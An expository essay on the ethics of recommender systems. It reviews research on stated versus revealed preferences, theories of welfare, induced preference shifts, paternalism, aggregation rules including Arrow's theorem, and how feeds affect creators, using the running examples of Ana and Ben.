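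This is evidence against the idea that hostility in feeds comes only from impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier Facebook research by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards the user's own group. The audit found the opposite for political groups. People may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, Ben isn't making a mistake that a moment's thought would correct.

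The result might change with more tweets to choose from. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of the twenty, so a user who would have welcomed a polite argument from the other side may not have been shown one. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the new feed became much less hostile and no longer leaned towards the user's own side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so its effect on users' behaviour is unknown.

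In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their broader values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

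The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each user and by how often posts from the accounts that user followed expressed them. They scored the match between the two rankings from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. They then looked at which of those posts the algorithm was more likely to promote into the For You feed. When the values it promoted were compared with users' own, the average score was −0.150. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts that expressed caring and concern for nature.

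The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a repeat of the study, the score was again negative for Democrats but slightly above zero for Republicans. The finding that the algorithm works against its users' values was therefore replicated only for Democrats.

This study doesn't simply contrast what users say with what they do, because following an account is also something a user does. Ana's choice of whom to follow may reflect her values well, even if what she watches at midnight doesn't. But people can also value exposure to other views, so they may still want to see a post that expresses someone else's values.

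### Likes, reposts and replies

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people reacted to posts during the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table uses the same score, from −1 to 1, to show how closely users' own values matched the values in the posts they reacted to.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
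| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had little to do with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but the code Twitter published in 2023 scored posts by weighting the predicted chance of a reply up to 27 times as heavily as that of a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest this can create a loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the algorithm predicts more replies to similar posts, and the user sees more of them and argues again.

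The loop is plausible, but the study did not test it experimentally, and the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had 961 reactions with value labels from 149 people. If 6.8% of those reactions were replies, the figures for replies are based on only about 65 replies, split between the parties.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, says that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. This claim goes further than the data, because likes and reposts were much more common than replies and generally matched people's values. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, is more careful in the article, saying that people sometimes engage because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

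Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in a post on X that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said it no longer did, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds, and that multiplying its effect by 15 for posts by friends had cut ragebait to around a tenth of its previous level. A reply to a friend is more likely than other replies to be part of a conversation the user wants.

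A platform can learn more by treating different kinds of reactions separately than by adding them all up as engagement. If Ana and Ben watch a clip for the same length of time, but Ben reposts it and Ana writes an angry reply, their reactions show a difference that their viewing time doesn't. But most people watch most videos without reacting, and if Ana and Ben both do that, the platform can't tell their opinions of the clip apart.

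### What people say when someone asks

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued that the field relied too heavily on building and judging recommender systems by what users do. They called this practice "behaviourism", after the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour. They wanted designers to listen to what users say about the items, the amount of control they would like, and their impressions of the system. Their main example was someone trying to change, for instance by becoming fitter or saving energy. Records of that person's current behaviour show the habits they want to leave behind, so a system that copies those habits can't help them change.

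Khambatta and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained software to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles, then used it to choose an article for each new participant. For 2,504 participants, the two predictions pointed to different articles. Of those given the "actual" choice, 52% decided to read it, compared with 40% of those given the "ideal" choice. All 2,504 then read their article, whatever they had decided, and rated it on seven-point scales.

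| Measure | "Actual" choice | "Ideal" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

If Ana is like these readers, she might enjoy the clip more than the news report but still think the report was a better use of her time. Feeling better off may not mean that a person's life is going better. The experiment shows that stated ideals predict something that clicks don't. But each person judged only one article, so it can't show whether they would keep using a feed full of what they would ideally choose.

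*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, which the researchers identified mainly by reliability ratings, but did not engage with posts from those sources more than with others.

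The researchers counted a person as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post one coin or none. Of the 38 people who met the other conditions, 34 had a gap. The coin condition is easy to meet, because a person with no preference who divided ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts would give most of them one coin. The study also excluded the other four people, because its purpose was to learn how people with a gap explain it. We can therefore learn a good deal from it about people like Ana, but almost nothing about people like Ben.

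Twenty people went on to an interview, where they built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary users. They mostly put reliable sources at the top and included about as wide a political mix as a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement on Facebook. This differs from the loss of opposing views in the Twitter audit, perhaps because people choose more even-handedly for someone else than for themselves. Four participants built feeds close to the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would, and the other two wanted trustworthy posts but didn't know which American sources were reliable.

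Kim and colleagues asked participants about imaginary users partly to stop them from giving answers that made them look good. Anyone who relies on stated preferences has this problem, since it is easy to say that you want accurate, balanced news, and it sounds better than saying that you want gossip. But asking about imaginary users changed the question, and a participant's opinion of what a young conservative ought to see is weak evidence of what the participant wants to see.

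People can also be wrong about what they are getting. On average, users in the study by Epstein and colleagues thought X's algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own, but it tended to do the reverse. Preferences can change too. One of the young adults pointed out that a person might feel liberal one day and something else the next.

The most practical difficulty is getting enough answers from users. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observation, and people get tired if an app keeps asking about individual posts. Asking about general values takes less effort, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that feeds ranked by the values users chose differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Platforms can also use a small number of answers to train a model that predicts how other users would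 answer. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already use such predictions in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay.

Predicted answers make up for missing data, but they keep any bias in the answers the model learned from. If people like Ana ask for the news report only because it sounds respectable, the model will learn to recommend it to her. Her behaviour can help to check this. If she keeps skipping the reports she asked for and never seems glad to have read one, the platform has reason to doubt her answer, just as her regret about the clip is a reason to doubt that watching it showed what she wanted.

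## When getting what one prefers is good for a person

Even if a platform knew Ana's preferences perfectly, it would still have to decide whether giving her what she prefers is good for her. The answer depends on what welfare is, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three kinds, and the division is still standard.

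### Three theories of welfare

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better when they get what they want. In the simplest version, the platform should show Ana whatever she most wants to see. This explains why a song can be good for her and not for Ben, and it means other people can't dictate what is good for her. But people often want things that make them worse off. Leiter Reports (2004), a philosophy blog, gives the examples of people with addictions, who want another whisky or another hand of blackjack, and people who lack relevant information. Some desires also seem to have nothing to do with one's own welfare. In one of Parfit's examples, he hopes that a sick stranger will recover. She does, long after he has forgotten her, but getting what he wanted doesn't make his life better. Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, or only desires about one's own life.

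Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering matter. A hedonist platform would try to measure Ana's mood while she watches the political clip and for the rest of the evening, instead of her choices. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists reply that people may just be attached to the lives they have.

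Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, the news report might be good for Ben even though he probably wouldn't approve of seeing it. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) comes close to this view. It proposes that recommenders become "eudaemonic" (from the Greek word for flourishing) and steer people towards the best lives for them. The most ambitious of these systems would meet a need before the person felt it. Ben can reasonably ask who decided what belongs on the list and why it applies to him.

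All three theories could support showing the hobby video to either user. They are more likely to conflict over showing Ben the clip. If he wants and enjoys it, desire theorists and hedonists have reason to recommend it, but an objective-list theorist may object that it leaves him misinformed.

### The justification that recommender research relies on

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research relies on the desire theory without having defended it. Researchers usually say that a system estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck take this as a claim about welfare, in which satisfying preferences is what makes an outcome good for users. With its steps written out, the justification might run as follows:

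1. What users do shows what they prefer.
2. Satisfying those preferences makes users better off.
3. The system discovers the preferences and does not create them.
4. Therefore, recommending what users will probably choose makes them better off.

Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. Their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a system recommends good items because it predicts choices well. A badly justified practice can still do good, though, so the argument doesn't show that feeds make people worse off.

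In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen objected to inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. A defender of the inference can reply that imperfect evidence is still evidence, and that readers in one experiment felt better off with articles chosen from their reactions than with random ones. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reactions show nothing, but it relies on the readers' own reports that they were better off, so the defender needs evidence besides behaviour.

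Inferring welfare from preferences is harder to defend. Economists who measure welfare by preferences usually count only those that stay the same across contexts, concern the person's own welfare, and rest on correct information. Preferences about what to see in a feed can fail each test. Ana may want the clip at midnight but not at noon, Ben may watch a charity appeal for someone else's sake, and a parent may want a vaccine video because he believes a false claim.

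The best reply comes from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson (2009), who argued that preferences are evidence of welfare, not what welfare consists of. People usually want their own lives to go well and know a lot about them, so their preferences are a good guide. This reply doesn't require defending the desire theory, but it makes the quality of the evidence depend on the conditions in which people choose. Someone's choice of a house, which they have probably thought about for months, is better evidence than their pausing on a video, which they may not have thought about at all.

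The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed handling preferences that change with context by discarding choices people make under a misunderstanding and accepting whatever uncertainty remains. Suppose Ana would pay £1 a month to keep hobby videos in her feed if asked at work, £3 if asked at home, and £10 if she wrongly believed that the videos counted towards a qualification. Discarding the £10 leaves the videos worth between £1 and £3 a month to her. This is enough to justify charging her 50p for them, but not to decide whether they are worth £2.

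Systems may create the preferences they are assumed to discover, because a prediction can change what it predicts, an effect researchers call performativity. If a platform predicts that Ben will like politics and shows him little else, he may come to like it, and the prediction will look accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes two opposing approaches that Khosrowi set out. One tries to limit such effects, while the other treats them as potentially good. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. Some predictions should change the outcome, as when a doctor warns a patient about an illness in time to prevent it. Teachers and friends also change people's tastes. But a platform that changes tastes can't justify doing so by saying that it satisfies the ones people already had, so it needs some other way to tell good changes from bad ones.

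A defender could also give up the claim about welfare. A sweet shop doesn't have to prove that each chocolate bar improves the customer's life, and a platform could say that it simply offers people things they are likely to choose. This position is consistent, but a company that takes it can't also use its predictions of what users will choose as evidence that its recommendations are good for them.

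### Preferences adapted to poor options

People often learn to want only what they can get. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may accept their situation and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on satisfied desires would understate how deprived they are.

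Similarly, someone whose language has few good videos may stop hoping for documentaries and be content with badly translated gossip. The user's viewing history then shows a liking for gossip, and it includes no documentaries for comparison. According to the simple desire theory, the user is doing well. A hedonist may agree if the contentment is real, while an objective-list theorist can point to the knowledge the user is missing.

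Not every adapted preference is suspect. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love chess has adapted to fewer options, and nobody needs to correct that. One useful test is whether the person would still choose the same thing after giving the alternatives a fair try. A platform can sometimes run this test by including a few good documentaries in a user's recommendations and seeing what the user chooses over several weeks. But it can't test options that nobody has made, and a user who has had little reason to read the news may need more than a few weeks to learn to value it.

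### Preferences the system produced

Parfit described someone who offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty. The drug gives no pleasure, but going without it hurts. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, the injection benefits you, because it gives you a strong desire that is satisfied every day. Parfit thought that hardly anyone would accept this, and that people's preferences about their lives as a whole matter more than the number of desires they satisfy.

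A recommender could do something similar by accident. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. Training a system to maximise long-term engagement therefore rewards it for moving users towards those tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict such changes in taste before a company launches a system, and to train the system to avoid them.

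Their method calculates an item's value to a user from numbers representing the user's tastes and the item's content, as matrix factorisation does. It assumes that users are more likely to choose items with higher values. The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates the user's current tastes at each step, and training adjusts it until those estimates, combined with the assumption about choice, predict users' actual choices. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers simulate what it would show, use the network to predict a choice, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat.

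The researchers then compare the predicted tastes with the user's initial tastes and with the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They treat both as "safe" baselines.

Suppose Ana starts with a taste of 1 for hobbies and 0.2 for politics, and a feed gradually reverses these numbers. A purely political clip is now worth 1 to her, so it gets full marks for engagement. But the clip would have been worth only 0.2 to the original Ana and, say, 0.4 to an Ana who had used a random feed. The penalised system adds the three values and gets 1.6. If it had left her tastes alone and shown her a hobby video, the values might have been 1, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 2.8, which gives the system an incentive not to change her tastes.

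Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by each set of tastes. A short-term system bases its recommendations only on the next choice, while a long-term one also accounts for later choices.

| System | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
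| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system achieved the most engagement by changing users so much that their original selves would have got nothing from its recommendations. With the penalty, its recommendations were far better for those original selves. The method still worked, with a total of 15.52, when the system trained on the network's estimates without access to the simulated users' true psychology.

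Engagement was about 30% lower with the penalty (5.28 against 7.49). Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would. The penalised system's higher total isn't independent evidence that users are better off, because the system was trained to raise that total. The researchers also designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would raise engagement, so the experiment doesn't show how much real feeds change people's tastes.

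More fundamentally, the penalty measures change whether or not it is bad. A feed that taught Ana to love opera could receive the same penalty as one that taught her to hate her neighbours. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. The method is useful as a warning that a system is changing people, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good for them.

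### Preferences a person would rather not have

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to be free of that desire, and Frankfurt thought the second desire expresses who the addict is. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) applies this distinction to feeds, arguing that systems relying on signals such as viewing time work against users' reflective desires by design.

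Some people want help resisting their own habits. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which Brown cites, 78% of participants set limits on their phones that they could not easily override. They kept using the limits through the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If Ana is like these participants, blocking the clip at midnight could satisfy one of her preferences.

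But a person can be wrong to want to be rid of a preference. A man whose family taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men may wish he didn't have it, and a feed that followed this wish would hide things that might help him accept himself. This is why it matters that Brown's account of authenticity, or being true to oneself, includes both acting on the desires one reflectively endorses and understanding oneself well enough to form the right ones.

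Brown describes how BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. If she had chosen everything in advance, she might never have seen them. Recommendations can also mislead. In Brown's invented example, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, decides that she must be behaving like one, and pulls away from her relatives. She was actually shown the posts because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. Brown therefore wants recommenders to ask users what they want and to explain what makes other users "similar" to them.

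### Better targets, and the charge of paternalism

Each of these hard cases gives a platform a reason to aim at something other than users' current preferences. The usual objection is that this is paternalism, meaning that it overrides or steers people's choices for their own good without their consent.

Vendrov and Nixon suggest optimising more for users' "extrapolated volition", meaning what they would choose if they were better informed and had longer to think. In one of their more modest examples, a platform could send users a monthly summary of the time they spent on politics, sports, entertainment and education, and let them set the proportions they would like. This involves little paternalism because users do the deliberating.

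A platform is much more paternalistic if it guesses the result of deliberation that never happened. Ana can't easily disprove a claim that she would want the news report if she knew better. Vendrov and Nixon also see a danger in versions that only partly succeed, such as a system that reduces all anger, including justified anger at a government's failure to plan for a hurricane.

Economists have debated a similar idea called preference purification, which tries to find people's true preferences by removing the errors from their choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it assumes each person has a perfectly rational agent inside, whose wishes a faulty psychology distorts. They consider this psychologically implausible. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a version without the inner agent,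 in which one can ask which preference fits best with the person's other attitudes. If Ana regrets the clips and plans to read more, her preference for fewer clips fits better than her preference for another one. This test seems right for a single evening, but it is less reliable after ten years with a feed, because the feed may have changed her regrets and plans too.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, proposes a more observable target: content that people would still be happy to have viewed weeks later. Users would rate items after a few days and occasionally be interviewed, and the system would combine their answers with what they are naturally drawn to. They could also ask for something specific, such as a video that is light but not mindless. This is less paternalistic than relying on an imaginary Ana, because Ana's own later verdict would count against the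 clip. But the company still decides to give that verdict more weight than what she wants tonight.

Forethought admits that people may struggle to say afterwards which items were worthwhile, and that a good system may need data that only such a system could collect. *Long Term User Value* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) suggests having small groups of users deliberate at length about what a feed should aim for, then applying the results to everyone. This makes better use of scarce data, but it replaces Ana's judgement with that of people who may not share her tastes.

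A change can also cause the later approval that is used to judge it. Many people in Ljubljana protested when the city planned to ban cars from its centre, but approval was high once the ban was in place. They may have learned that their fears were wrong, or they may just have got used to it. A feed that trains on users' approval several weeks later could also succeed by changing what they approve of, so it would need a check like the one Carroll and colleagues propose.

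Another obstacle is that good recommendations can cost a platform money. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith recalls building a simple job recommender that matched people who had viewed the same jobs. It served users well because the employers who paid for the site also wanted good matches. But it drew so many people away from the site's paid search page that the company lost thousands of dollars a day. Griffith thinks a platform that depends on advertising would stop recommending what users endorse in the long term as soon as doing so reduced viewing.

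Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, rather than counting their satisfied desires. His standard example compares a rich person who fasts with a poor person who starves. They eat equally little, but the rich person could choose to eat. By this standard, a feed serves Ben well if he can easily find reliable news when he wants it, even if he usually watches clips. A report ranked four-hundredth doesn't give him that ability, because he will never scroll that far.

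This approach helps with adapted preferences, since a person who has stopped wanting documentaries still lacks the chance to watch them. It is less paternalistic than requiring Ben to watch the news. But someone has to choose which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. A feed also can't expand all capabilities at once, because every option it promotes takes space from another.

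Brown's proposals could be criticized as paternalistic if a company decides for itself which of Ana's desires are truly hers. This criticism is weaker if the company asks her and explains its recommendations, although many users ignore the controls they already have.

### Whether engagement ranking avoids paternalism

Ranking by engagement requires a value judgment, although a defender can say that it avoids all these problems because the company gives people what they choose and keeps its opinions to itself. Stray and colleagues argue that no method of ethics is entirely neutral, since even if users voted on the rules, someone would have to decide what they voted on. In Ana's disagreement with herself, a company that gives watching a weight of 1 and regret a weight of 0 has decided to count what she does at midnight and ignore what she thinks the next morning.

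This reply shows that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but not that it is paternalistic. The company may not be trying to do Ana any good, and she may mind a pushy salesman less than a pushy parent. The reply also doesn't show that every other target is acceptable. Letting Ana set her own limit on political clips respects her wishes far more than secretly filtering her feed according to what a wiser Ana might want.

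Relying on what users say is less paternalistic, but it makes the platform more likely to act on preferences shaped by poor options or earlier recommendations. If Ben approves of political clips because he has been shown them for years, he will say he approves when the platform asks, and he may say the same a month later. A platform that respects his answer may be reinforcing a preference it helped create, while one that overrides it needs evidence that the clips are bad for him, which his approval can't provide.

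## Conflicts between users that personalisation leaves in place

Suppose a platform has worked out what is good for Ana and what is good for Ben. It may then seem to have nothing left to settle between them. A newspaper editor has to choose one front page for every reader, but a feed can give Ana the hobby video and Ben the political clip. The argument from separate feeds runs as follows:

1. A recommender system can show each user a different item.
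2. What it shows one user doesn't affect how well it can serve another.
3. Therefore, it can do its best for every user at once, without weighing one person's tastes against another's.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes an imaginary recommender for which this argument works. It knows exactly how much each user values each item, and neither the items nor the users' tastes ever change. It maximises the total benefit to users by giving each of them their favourite item, so it can choose for each user without considering the others. Boutilier and colleagues, who wrote the paper at Google Research, say that most real systems of any importance also optimise for one user at a time.

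Real platforms don't meet these conditions. Even if we set aside what Ben's clip may do to political relations between him and Ana, the first condition fails wherever users share a screen, and the second fails in places because users share a model and a supply of creators.

### One slot for four people

Front pages and trending lists show many people the same thing. Reddit's r/popular feed is one example. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) measured how the rate of commenting on a post and undesirable activity around it affect its rank there. Several people can also share a personal feed. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that the system treats a family sharing a Netflix account as one user.

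In these cases the platform needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one choice. Suppose a shared slot serves Ana and three users with Ben's tastes. The table uses the earlier endorsement figures, each of which is a chance of approval.

| Item | Ana | Each of the three | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political clip | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Hobby video | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
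| News report | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A utilitarian rule picks the item with the highest sum, which is the clip. A "maxmin" rule picks the item whose worst-off user does best, which is the hobby video. Both rules use the same correct predictions, so better data would not make them pick the same item.

If the slot shows the clip instead of the hobby video, Ana loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.2. Two users like Ben would balance her loss, and with a third the total favours the clip. A majority vote would choose the clip even with only two of them, because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. The maxmin rule has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many people gain or lose. If a thousand users like Ben shared the slot with Ana, it would still choose the hobby video, and about 200 fewer people would approve of what they saw than with the clip.

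Boutilier and colleagues also describe rules that maximise the sum but limit how much any individual can lose. Suppose nobody may be left more than 0.3 below their own favourite. This excludes the clip, which leaves Ana 0.5 below hers, and the news report, which leaves the others 0.5 below theirs. The hobby video wins, but this result depends on the limit and baseline someone chose. With a limit of 0.5, the clip would win again.

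### What Arrow's theorem proves

Adding Ana's 0.2 to the others' 0.8s gives 2.6, the number of people the platform expects to approve of the clip. But Ana may feel strongly about it while the others only mildly approve, and the sum treats their feelings as equally strong. Economists call the difficulty of comparing strength of feeling between people the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. A cautious designer might try to avoid it by using only each person's ranking of the items.

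The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this approach has a limit. His theorem applies when a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and it shows that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
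- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting can leave a group without a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranks the news report first, then the hobby video, then the clip. A second user ranks the hobby video first, then the clip, then the report, and a third ranks the clip first, then the report, then the hobby video. A majority prefers the report to the hobby video, the hobby video to the clip, and the clip to the report, so the group's preferences form a circle.

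This doesn't happen in every group. With any mixture of users like Ana and users like Ben, nobody puts the hobby video last, and majority voting gives a consistent ranking apart from ties. Boutilier and colleagues explain that the theorem means only that, for any rule without a dictator, some set of preferences will make the rule do something most people would consider unreasonable. A platform can still find that one rule suits its users' actual preferences better than another.

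The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings and make no comparisons between people. It doesn't cover the sum and maxmin rules, which compare Ana's scores with other people's. If those scores are comparable, both rules meet versions of all three conditions. Boutilier and colleagues conclude from Arrow's theorem that it is pointless to look for a universal rule based on principles nobody could dispute. The theorem supports this conclusion for rules based on rankings. The better evidence for rules based on comparable scores is that the sum and maxmin rules both look reasonable but choose different items for Ana's group.

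People can also misreport their preferences. If the platform adds up what users tell it, Ana can report scores of 0 for the clip and 1 for the hobby video. The hobby video then beats the clip by 2.8 to 2.4, and she gets a video she really values at 0.6 instead of a clip she values at 0.2. A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, outside simple settings, no rule without a dictator can make honesty everyone's best policy in every case. Boutilier and colleagues think this matters somewhat less in practice than Arrow's result, because lying successfully takes a lot of information and calculation and often changes the outcome very little.

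### Separate feeds from a shared model

Because the system learns from everyone's reactions, what Ben watches affects what it predicts for Ana. This usually helps them both, because neither has produced enough data to train a good model alone. But models are normally trained to reduce the average error across all the data, and a large group affects that average more than a small one does.

Suppose a system can't yet tell a hundred new users apart. Ninety would rate a song 5 and ten would rate it 1. If the system must predict one rating for all of them, 4.6 gives the smallest average squared error, but it is wrong by 0.4 for the ninety and by 3.6 for the ten. The root mean squared error is 1.2, which doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. The hidden attributes in matrix factorisation can have the same bias. If a model has room for one more attribute, training may add one that slightly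 improves predictions for a common taste rather than one that greatly improves them for a rare taste. Larger models and longer records for each user reduce this conflict, so it is worst for new users with unusual tastes.

People who react more often can have more influence on a shared model than the majority does. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) simulates a popularity-based ranking and checks the simulation against experiments with human participants. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, content consumed by people with more extreme views became more popular. Less extreme users then saw and consumed more of it. The study did not test whether this had a lasting effect on opinions, but it is evidence that more personalisation can increase how much one group's behaviour affects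 another group's feed.

Users also act as test audiences for each other. Milano and colleagues describe a film service that can recommend either a well-rated film or a new one that hardly anyone has seen. The well-rated film is the safer choice for the viewer, but recommending the new one would give the system more information, which could improve its recommendations to everyone else. A good new film might never reach the people who would like it if the service made only safe recommendations, but when the service experiments, the first viewers bear most of the risk of watching something they dislike.

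### Creators who need an audience

So far the supply of items has been fixed, but people make these items and may stop if too few users see their work. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and any creator who reaches fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the system gives every user their favourite, the second creator reaches only three users and leaves, and those three users then have only the first creator.

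The system could have avoided this by sending the second creator one of the five users, someone with almost no preference between the two creators. Suppose that user values the first creator's work at 0.55 and the second's at 0.50, while the three others value the first's at 0.4 and the second's at 0.6. In each later period, one person loses 0.05 and three people gain 0.2 each, so the total rises by 0.55. If the user with the weakest preference among the five would instead have lost 0.8, a system that maximised the total would have let the second creator leave, and the three users would have been worse off.

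The example is deliberately simple, since real creators don't all leave at a known threshold and may have other platforms to go to. It still refutes the second premise of the argument from separate feeds, because the system gave every user the best available item and left three of them worse off than they needed to be. The remedy also has a downside for the user who gets a second choice, probably without knowing why.

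Competition for attention can discourage people from creating. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an experiment on a large video platform from 8 to 15 January 2021. The platform randomly placed 10% of its users in a treatment group and another 10% in a control group. It stopped recommending a set of very popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators, to the treatment group. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching videos than the control group but uploaded 2.71% more.

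Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing very popular creators makes ordinary users think the competition is too strong. People who watch less also have more time to film. Either way, the recommendations that kept individual users watching longest reduced the supply of videos for everyone else. It is less clear whether the extra videos were worth the lost viewing, since the experiment lasted eight days and the treated users' own videos attracted no more engagement than before.

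Users whose feeds never overlap can still affect each other through the way their money is divided. Milano and colleagues describe how Spotify pooled subscriptions and divided the money among artists by their share of all streams. Suppose Ana and Ben each pay £10, Ana plays a little-known band 10 times, and Ben plays a star 90 times. Ignoring Spotify's own share, the star gets £18 and the band gets £2, although Ana never played the star. If the service divided each person's payment separately, each act would get £10. Under the pooled system, heavy listeners have more influence over which kinds of music artists can make a living from, and so over what music will be available to Ana.

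### Creators who change what they make

Creators can also stay on a platform but change what they make. A creator with time for only one video faces the same choice as the platform with one shared slot. By the earlier engagement figures, Ana and three users like Ben would together watch the clip to the end 2.9 times on average, the hobby video 2.0 times and the news report 1.0 time. If the platform uses completed views to decide how widely to show a video, the creator has a reason to make the clip, which would leave Ana with fewer hobby videos to choose from.

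Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies this reasoning to false information. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, so people who post learn what will spread. Over time this changes what is available to everyone. In his view, it also explains how feeds can do serious harm even though experiments have found differing effects on individuals. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several of their political attitudes over three months, but the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues did shift some opinions.

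Experiments like these compare users who have different feeds at the same time. Both groups still choose from posts by the same creators, so if ranking has already changed what those creators write, the comparison won't show that change. This makes Clementson's argument hard to test or dismiss. His essay is a commentary, and support for its argument depends on evidence about how creators behave.

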